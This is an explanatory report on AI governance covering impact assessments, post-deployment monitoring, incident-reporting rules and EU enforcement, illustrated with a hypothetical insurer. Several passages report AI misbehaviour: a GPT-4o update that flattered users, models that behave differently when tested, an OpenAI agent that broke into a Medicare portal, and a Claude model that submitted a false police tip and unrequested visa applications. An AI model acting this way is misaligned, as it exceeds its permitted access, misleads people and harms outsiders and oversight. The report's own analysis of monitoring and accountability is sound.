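An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. It starts with the people affected, unlike tests for bias or memorisation, which measure the model itself. The assessment can lead the organisation to decide not to use the model.

### The steps

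Assessors start by describing the use precisely enough to examine it. For the insurer, they could write that the tool condenses 50,000 applications a year into short summaries, which staff read before they set premiums. "AI-supported underwriting" would be too vague to examine.

They then list the people affected, including those who never use the system. For an insurer's summarising tool, that means people such as an applicant and her brother, who hasn't applied for insurance but whose cancer she mentions in her family history.

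For each group, assessors name specific harms and rate how likely and how severe they are. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a method for researchers who apply for EU grants. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines the probability of harm, its gravity, the number of people exposed and the effort needed to undo it. Assessors don't convert the ratings into numbers or average them, because a low risk to privacy cannot make up for a very high risk of discrimination. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, offers a free program that also rates four indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

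Next, the assessors choose measures against the harms, but these measures can conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give the example of audit logs, which make a system more accountable but create a new privacy risk. They advise assessors to look for measures that serve several aims and to justify any remaining trade-offs.

Someone with the authority to stop the project then decides whether it goes ahead. This decision is probably a formality if the launch date is already fixed when the assessment starts. The organisation publishes the assessment result, or at least a summary, and reviews it whenever the system or its use changes.

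A large organisation also has to decide which systems to assess first. At the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, the team began with high-risk or frequently used algorithms. It covered only systems developed in-house, so another company using the same approach would miss any tools it had bought.

### A short assessment for the insurer

Suppose a trial shows that the summarising tool leaves out a relevant fact in 2% of applications written in fluent German and 6% of those in poor German. If 4,000 of the 50,000 applicants write poor German, the tool will leave out a relevant fact for 240 of them each year, even though the overall rate would be only 2.3%.

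| People affected | Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a poor command of German | The summary omits or distorts a fact, they pay too much, and they are less able to spot the mistake or appeal | High | High | Staff price these applications from the originals; applicants get an explanation in their own language |
| Applicants with rare illnesses | The tool confuses their illness with a more serious one | Medium | High | A medical adviser checks every diagnosis on a list of rare illnesses |
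| Relatives named in family histories | Their diagnoses spread to people who do not need them | Medium | Medium | The tool leaves out relatives' names |
| Pricing staff | Managers raise their targets, so they stop checking the originals | High | Medium | The insurer sets a minimum checking time and reviews targets quarterly |

On this evidence, the board could approve the tool for applications in fluent German only. Staff would read the others in full until a new trial showed that the gap had closed. Reading takes longer, so these applicants could wait longer for cover. The insurer should therefore set the same deadline for both groups and pay for the extra staff time.

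### The main forms of assessment

| Form | Who must do it | What it covers | Who sees it | Penalty for skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Controllers whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | Purpose, necessity, risks to people, safeguards | Usually only the organisation | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
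| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Certain deployers of high-risk systems | Manner and frequency of use, people affected, harms, human oversight, response if harm occurs | The national supervisory authority | Depends on national law |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments that automate decisions or parts of them | 65 questions on risk, 41 on safeguards | The public | No fine |
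| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Nobody; voluntary | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whoever the user chooses | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Effects on individuals, groups and society, including foreseeable misuse | Whoever the organisation chooses | None, apart from any in the contract |

The insurer already needs a data protection impact assessment, because it uses health data on a large scale. If the risk remains high despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

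Article 27 of the AI Act will apply from December 2027. It covers public bodies, providers of public services, and financial firms and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) by CECU, a Spanish consumer federation that considers this scope too narrow. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of certain duties, but Article 27 is not among them, so the penalty could vary from country to country.

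The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for these assessments in November 2026. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked deployers to volunteer to test the draft. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to their national authority. Until then, the insurer could work from *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide is mainly for public bodies, but other organisations can use it.

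The AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. Its users first examine the context to decide how much assessment the system needs. They then plan how to involve the people affected, rate the risks and draw up a plan to reduce them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives similar guidance on carrying out and documenting an assessment. It complements the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 42005 itself.

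### Can a privacy assessment do both jobs?

As first adopted, the AI Act required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment (European Union, 2024). The amendment of July 2026 lets deployers refer to the data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already meets a duty under Article 27 (Council of the EU, 2026), so the insurer doesn't have to describe its data twice.

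Critics worry that deployers will do little else. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with other rights groups, points out that some harms come from automation or a system's design rather than from personal data. The pressure on the insurer's pricing staff is an example. Data protection assessments should in theory cover all fundamental rights, but EDRi and Mantelero both find that they concentrate on data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* notes that they also usually stay private.

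Under the amended wording, a deployer can rely only on duties it has already met, so a mere cross-reference to the privacy assessment isn't enough. But someone at the authority has to open that assessment and check that the duties were met. A combined form would reduce the temptation to submit only a cross-reference. APDCAT's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* puts both assessments in one 64-page document and includes a section for the views of the people whose data the organisation uses.

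### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's questionnaire produces a score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the 41 questions on safeguards up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of 169 determines the level:

- level I, little or no impact: up to 25%;
- level II, moderate: 26% to 50%;
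- level III, high: 51% to 75%;
- level IV, very high: 76% or more.

If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Suppose a project has a raw risk score of 95:

| | 61 safeguard points (79%) | 62 safeguard points (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | None | 15% |
| Final score | 95 | 95 × 0.85 = 80.75 |
| Share of 169 | 56% | 48% |
| Level | III | II |

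Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, a single point can move a system with a raw score from about 87 to 99 down a level, which changes what the department must do. At level III, a person must make the final decision, while at level II the system may decide without direct human involvement. Departments first fill in the questionnaire at the design stage, when the safeguards may still be only planned. They must complete it again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built.

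The deduction seems hard to earn, as neither of two assessed tools got it. IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, gave one of its tools a raw score of 52, which put it at level II, and 35 points for safeguards. An employment insurance tool in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* had a raw score of 30 and 29 points for safeguards, which put it at level I, which requires no peer review.

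Departments can complete the questionnaire quickly and outsiders can compare the results, but adding up points has the weakness that Mantelero's method avoids. The questions about impact on people are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A project with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score only 31%, which is level II. Real projects with severe effects would probably get points in other areas too, but the formula doesn't guarantee them a high level. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk lowers the score.

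The Treasury Board team regards the tool as a work in progress and has changed its questions and scoring over time, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page says anyone may reuse the software. The insurer could borrow the questions, but it would do better to ignore the total score and separately discuss each answer that raises a serious concern.

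### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required annual impact assessments for high-risk AI, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops those assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), starts on 1 January 2027 and covers insurance. Companies must tell people when they use a covered system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, describe the system's role in it. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed.

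A legal challenge by xAI might delay Colorado's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the detailed rules were still in draft in October and that the state said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

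The insurer's tool would probably fall under the Colorado law if it influenced whether people there could get cover, or on what terms. The law covers even systems that only assist a decision, if their output is more than a trivial factor (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's new rules, which start on the same day, apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement, and they don't list insurance.

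Colorado no longer requires a study before a model is used and instead provides remedies afterwards. These remedies help applicants who know they got a bad decision and have time to dispute it. They do less for applicants with poor English, who may not realise that the summary omitted something. The new law doesn't require the company to look for a pattern among these applicants.

### What completed assessments have achieved

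Many organisations don't complete an assessment. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that Dutch government bodies were using or testing. These bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register.

By 2024, Canada's federal government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments, while a register published that year by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the government. The gap overstates how many assessments are missing, because the rules don't cover tools that play no part in decisions about people, or systems built before April 2020.

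Assessments can also come late. Canada's immigration department began sorting visa applications from China and India by computer in 2018, but published an assessment only in January 2022, when it extended the method to visitor visa applications from all other countries. The delay was lawful because the first version predated the rules, but by then the department had invested four years in the approach.

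It is much harder to find out how often an assessment changes or stops a project. Canadian departments publish the final version just before launch, so there may be no public record of a project that was cancelled because of an earlier draft. To count these cases, outsiders would need the drafts, or at least a list of abandoned projects.

Older research suggests that the quality of a privacy assessment depends partly on the assessors' expertise and independence. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two American departments handled radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment was cursory, while Homeland Security took the privacy risks more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had its own experts and some independence. For the insurer,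 this is a reason to have someone other than the product owner lead the assessment.

### Who gets a say

In a consultation, an organisation asks people for their views but makes the decision itself. The insurer, for example, might consult an advice centre for migrants about its draft explanations. In co-design, people help to choose the system's goals, data or rules. Applicants with limited German would help decide what a summary must contain and write some of the test cases. People with a power to refuse can stop the system, so a panel of applicants could block its launch.

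European law requires little consultation with the people affected. The GDPR requires controllers to seek their views only "where appropriate". *Proposing PaFRIA*, which outlines a participatory process, notes that the AI Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders in the rights assessment. However, Article 27 of the Act doesn't require it. In Canada, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 safeguard points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, five more than it needs for the deduction.

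Amsterdam took unusual care over Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city hired outside experts, tested for bias and consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. It went ahead with a pilot even though the council opposed the system, according to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

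An early version had wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality, so the developers adjusted the training data. In the 2023 pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the right applications. The council had no power to stop the project, but the city abandoned it because of this evidence from real applications.

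In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane and colleagues call the misuse of consultation "participation-washing". An organisation does this when it collects opinions on details, ignores objections to the project itself, and then cites the meetings as proof of support. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found a similar weakness in research projects, most of which consulted people without giving them much power over the system.

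A veto has problems too. A panel of ten applicants may not represent the other 49,990, and blocking the tool could deny those applicants faster decisions. The insurer would also have to find people who don't write German well and have little reason to trust the company. A reasonable compromise would let the panel demand a test before launch and publish its objections alongside the insurer's answers. The insurer should pay the members and consult them before it signs contracts. A record of what the insurer changed in response would help outsiders judge whether the consultation mattered.

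### Models with open-ended uses

These methods work best when a system has a stated purpose, which the open-weight model lacks. If the insurer gave all its staff a general chatbot based on the model, one employee might use it to polish a letter and another to ask whether a claimant was lying. No assessor could list every use in advance, let alone rate the harms.

David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and change is expensive.

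One option is to assess each use instead of the model, as Article 27 does. The insurer can then study its own summaries without predicting how everyone else will use the same model. But thousands of deployers may each judge their own use harmless while nobody assesses the combined effect. For example, many insurers might overcharge the same group because their tools share a fault.

Organisations can also assess impact by collecting scenarios from people with different experience. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked news readers, journalists and technology developers to write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news. This can reveal harms that a company's own staff would miss. It doesn't show how often those harms would occur, so it is more useful for identifying harms than for rating them.

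An organisation can also limit a model to uses it can assess. The insurer could build its tool to accept only insurance applications and produce only summaries in a fixed format. The insurer would need a new assessment before anyone used the summaries for something else, such as investigating fraud. It could also start with 500 applications, check the premiums against ones set from the original documents, and revise its ratings before processing more.

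## What should be monitored after release, and who must be told when something goes wrong?

Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to collect and review evidence on how a released system behaves and how people use it. The insurer needs it because a trial on 500 applications gives little idea of how its tool will behave over the next three years. In that time, customers will mention new drugs, staff will find new uses for the tool, and someone will change its instructions.

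### Why tests before release are not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, gives three reasons to keep measuring AI systems after release. Testers work in a controlled setting, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so their results may not match what they do in normal use. The report draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

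Users and their expectations also change. Afdideh and colleagues use "prompt drift" for changes in how people interact with a model, and "alignment drift" for changes in safety or cultural standards while the model stays the same. Software can detect a change in the incoming letters by comparing them with last year's. Detecting a change in the right answer to a letter costs much more, because people have to read and label new examples.

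New uses are harder to detect. An employee might paste letters into a chatbot on a personal account, where the insurer has no records. Participants in the NIST workshops described such hidden use as an obstacle to monitoring.

The system can change too. A company that rents a model over the internet may get a new version under the old name, so it should ask for a fixed version. The insurer's downloaded weights stay the same until it replaces them, but the system's instructions, filters and document store can change at any time. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change of this kind.

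Agents are systems that use a model to take actions, such as opening web pages or submitting forms. They add a further problem because an agent may submit a form before anyone reads it, whereas a clerk can throw away a model's bad draft.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas and reinforced users' doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

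The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Within days, users were posting examples of the flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

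OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old version and millions of people could see the fault. It would not have found the problem from its ratings, since people tend to like flattery. The insurer could miss a fault in the same way if it measured only customer satisfaction, which would probably rise if a chatbot promised everyone that their claims would be paid. The insurer needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on pleasing the customer, such as checking a sample of replies against the policy terms.

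### A monitoring plan for the insurer

Suppose the insurer carries out a new impact assessment and then opens its drafting tool to policyholders as a chat assistant. The assistant gives 20,000 replies a day, and no clerk reads them first. The pricing staff continue to use the summaries. A plan for both might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 3,000 replies a month, read by staff | One seriously harmful reply, or minor faults in more than 1% | Head of customer service | Contact the customer the same day; search for similar replies |
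| Complaints about wrong facts | 16 in a week (the usual number is 10) | Complaints manager | Read them all and look for a common cause within two days |
| Refusals and errors, by language and topic | One group's rate is 1.5 times the average for two weeks | Product owner | Send that group's questions to staff until the gap closes |
| Summaries that pricing staff accept unchanged | More than 95% | Head of pricing | Insert summaries with known errors and count how many staff notice |
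| Attempts to get another customer's data | One success | Security team | Block the route and search the logs for earlier attempts |
| Actions outside the permitted list | One | Duty engineer | Stop the system at once |

The fourth signal concerns the staff rather than the model. Rao and colleagues call this human factors monitoring and list it with five other categories: functionality, operations, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It made up a larger share of the comments at their workshops than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected it.

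A lower alert threshold catches more real changes but causes more false alarms. If complaints average 10 a week and the threshold is 16, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 20 weeks. If the true rate doubles to 20, 84% of weeks will reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut false alarms to about one in five years, but only 53% of weeks at the doubled rate would reach it. The lower threshold looks better here, because reading 16 complaints takes one person a morning.

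The duty engineer also needs the authority to switch off the assistant at any hour without calling a meeting. To roll back a change, she needs the earlier instructions, filters and documents as well as the earlier weights, and she should practise before an emergency. Rolling back can conflict with erasure, though. If the insurer has promised to destroy models trained on a customer's letters, it can't keep last quarter's model as a spare. Once it destroys them, it has to fall back on the original open-weight model or its own staff.

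### What alerts and samples can show

Suppose 10 of the assistant's 20,000 daily replies are harmful. An automatic detector catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per day | 10 | 19,990 | 20,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| No alert | 1 | 19,790 | 19,791 |

Only about 4% of the alerts are real. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take more than ten hours a day, and reviewers who find nothing wrong 22 times out of 23 will probably start to skim.

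A second check can reduce the number of alerts staff review. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff get about 18 alerts a day, of which 8 are real. But the two checks together miss almost 2 of the 10 harmful replies, while the first check alone misses 1. These figures depend on the checks making different mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar language models.

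False alarms are a bigger problem when the fault is rare. After some of its models had attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A detector with only one false alarm per million would have flagged about 481 harmless transcripts.

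The random sample can miss rare faults. Suppose staff read 3,000 replies and find no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. Staff therefore can't rule out a fault rate of about one in 1,000, or 20 faulty replies a day. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the fault rate (at 95% confidence) at about 3 ÷ n after n clean items.

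At the rate in the first example, one in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful reply in 22% of months. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, staff would have to read 30,000 replies without finding a fault, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The limit is much higher for small groups. If 8% of the replies go to customers who write poor German, the sample contains about 240 of them, and even if staff find no faults in those, the fault rate for that group could be as high as one in 80.

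The insurer needs both methods. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common faults are, and it is the only way to learn what the detector misses. The detector finds individual harmful replies in time to contact the customer.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Neither method reveals uses that nobody thought to look for. In 2024 Anthropic described a system for this purpose in *Clio*, by Alex Tamkin and colleagues. It works in four steps:

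1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and a model checks the rest for private information.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

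An analyst at the insurer would see that several hundred people had asked how to appeal against a rejected claim, but not who they were. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. It also showed where the company's filters wrongly flagged harmless requests, such as job seekers' questions about their own CVs.

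Such a system discards small groups to protect privacy, so it would never show a single disastrous reply to one customer. Tamkin and colleagues, as cited by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and warn that patterns found in one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

Clio protects privacy with several imperfect filters, with no mathematical limit on what could leak. In *Urania* (2025), Google researchers proposed a version that sets such a limit using differential privacy, but the added noise makes the groups less precise. OpenAI took a simpler approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), where classifiers sorted messages into fixed categories and no researcher read them. Fixed categories work well for counting known uses but are poor at discovering new ones.

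The public sees little of what companies learn this way. Wan and colleagues found that use and impact after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The maker of the insurer's open-weight model may not know much either, because it can't see the conversations of people who run the model on their own machines, so probably nobody will monitor the insurer's assistant if the insurer doesn't.

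### Watching users and protecting them

Monitoring is sometimes meant to identify an individual. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a woman in Florida who was facing a felony charge in October 2026 after Anthropic told the police about her conversations with Claude, which involved violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such reports within six weeks. The other involved a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either report.

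A company that reads a credible threat and ignores it may share responsibility for what follows. But people tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and they may stop asking for help if they think someone is reading. Each false alert also leads an employee to open a private conversation needlessly. At 200 false alerts a day, the insurer's staff would open 73,000 such conversations a year, many of them about illness.

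The insurer could reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged passage and hiding the customer's name until a second person agrees that the danger is real. It should publish what its software flags, who may read a conversation and when it would call the emergency services. If a customer writes that she wants to kill herself, the assistant can offer a crisis line and a human adviser at once, before any employee has to decide whether to identify her.

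### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September, saying it had found no evidence that patients' records were accessed.

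OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found and used. The agency's staff read it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government was also slow.

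In a test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an imaginary witness. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

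On 28 September, Anthropic found in its logs a false tip that Claude had sent to the police during a test, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip, which their website had marked as spam. In another Anthropic test, a model sent the US State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August, which the company also discovered only in late September.

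Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that went to spam, but the outcome was partly luck, because a detective who read it could have spent days looking for the witness.

Each case contains two delays:

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to its discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
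| From discovery to telling those affected | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

In both cases the company found the event by searching old logs, so live monitoring either missed it or did not exist. A company that deleted its logs after a month would have found nothing. Privacy law encourages early deletion, but the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The insurer could keep records of actions for longer than it keeps the text of conversations, which is usually more sensitive.

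Actions are also easier to monitor than text. Judging whether a reply is harmful takes interpretation, but a program can recognise a form submission with hardly any false alarms. If Anthropic's software had blocked every submission to sites outside an approved list, the gap in the instructions wouldn't have mattered. After the incidents, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

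Both events happened during testing or internal use, so monitoring that began on release day would have missed them. It has to start as soon as a system can affect anyone outside the organisation.

### Who must be told, and how soon

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that has systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
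| AI Act, Article 72 | None: providers of high-risk systems must monitor them throughout their lifetime | None | Nobody routinely; the plan is part of the technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where it happened |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |
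| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | State AI office in the Department of Financial Services |

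The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires serious incidents to be reported without "undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the companies that signed it.

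SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The critical safety incidents it defines mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. The Medicare break-in and the false tip, the two incidents that embarrassed governments most directly, would not clearly have met either law's definition, so both could have gone unreported.

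The deadlines mostly run from when the company learns of an incident, so they shorten only the delay between learning of it and reporting it. A 15-day limit would have made OpenAI write to Services Australia by 27 August, still 69 days after the break-in. Anthropic took nine days, which would have met that limit but not a 72-hour one. A company that monitors less also learns of fewer incidents and has fewer to report. Article 72 addresses this by requiring monitoring, but only for high-risk systems.

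The White House has asked for more than the state laws do. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force then asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

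The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. There is a good argument for some protection, because a company that expects punishment has less reason to search its logs. The Philadelphia police would probably never have learned of the false tip if Anthropic had not searched its own. The American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Protection for AI companies should have comparable limits, so that a company can't escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first.

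Even a company willing to report a problem may not know where to report it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops were unsure whether to report a model's behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security flaw, and the public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. For example, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a break-in by an AI agent, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

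### The insurer's own reports

The insurer is most likely to face the GDPR's deadline. If the assistant shows one customer another's diagnosis, the insurer must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, and will probably have to tell the customer whose diagnosis was revealed. Separate EU rules on digital resilience in finance can require a first notice of major technical incidents within a day.

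From December 2027, the pricing summaries may also fall under Article 73. If they lead staff to overcharge an ethnic group unlawfully, that could count as a serious incident. As the provider of its own tool, the insurer would report the incident. An insurer that had bought the tool would have to inform both the supplier and the authority.

Discrimination of this kind emerges as a pattern over months, so it is hard to say exactly when the insurer became aware of it. The insurer would be wise to count the reporting deadline from the day a signal crossed its threshold and send an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows. It should also save a copy of the faulty system before changing anything because, until the authorities have been told, the article forbids changes that could obscure the cause.

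The insurer should also report the fault to the maker of the open-weight model, with customers' details removed, since other companies may be running the same model with the same fault. The insurer also needs an address where outsiders can report problems with its own assistant, and staff to read those reports, including at weekends.

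## What have regulators and courts done when these duties were not met?

Regulators have punished few companies for breaching these duties, partly because many of the rules are new. In the EU, the main enforcer for large language models is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. It gained the power to investigate and fine companies on 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but had not announced a fine.

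### What the AI Office can do

The Office prefers to start by talking to providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. If talking is not enough, the Office can:

- demand documents and information (Article 91 of the AI Act);
- evaluate a model, and demand access to it for that purpose (Article 92);
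- order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The percentage is the higher figure only for companies with an annual turnover above €500 million. For a laboratory with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of that turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A recall would have little effect on a model like the insurer's, because the maker can't delete open weights that others have already downloaded.

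The Office also relies on outsiders to report problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool for the public, a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build systems on someone else's model. The insurer could use the last channel if the maker of its open-weight model failed to supply information the Act requires.

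Critics doubt that the EU AI Office has enough people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Even if all the new posts went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have only 110 people between them.

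A small team can still be effective if it concentrates on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told Soares that the Office should focus on the developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Fines could provoke a political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

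### The first requests for information

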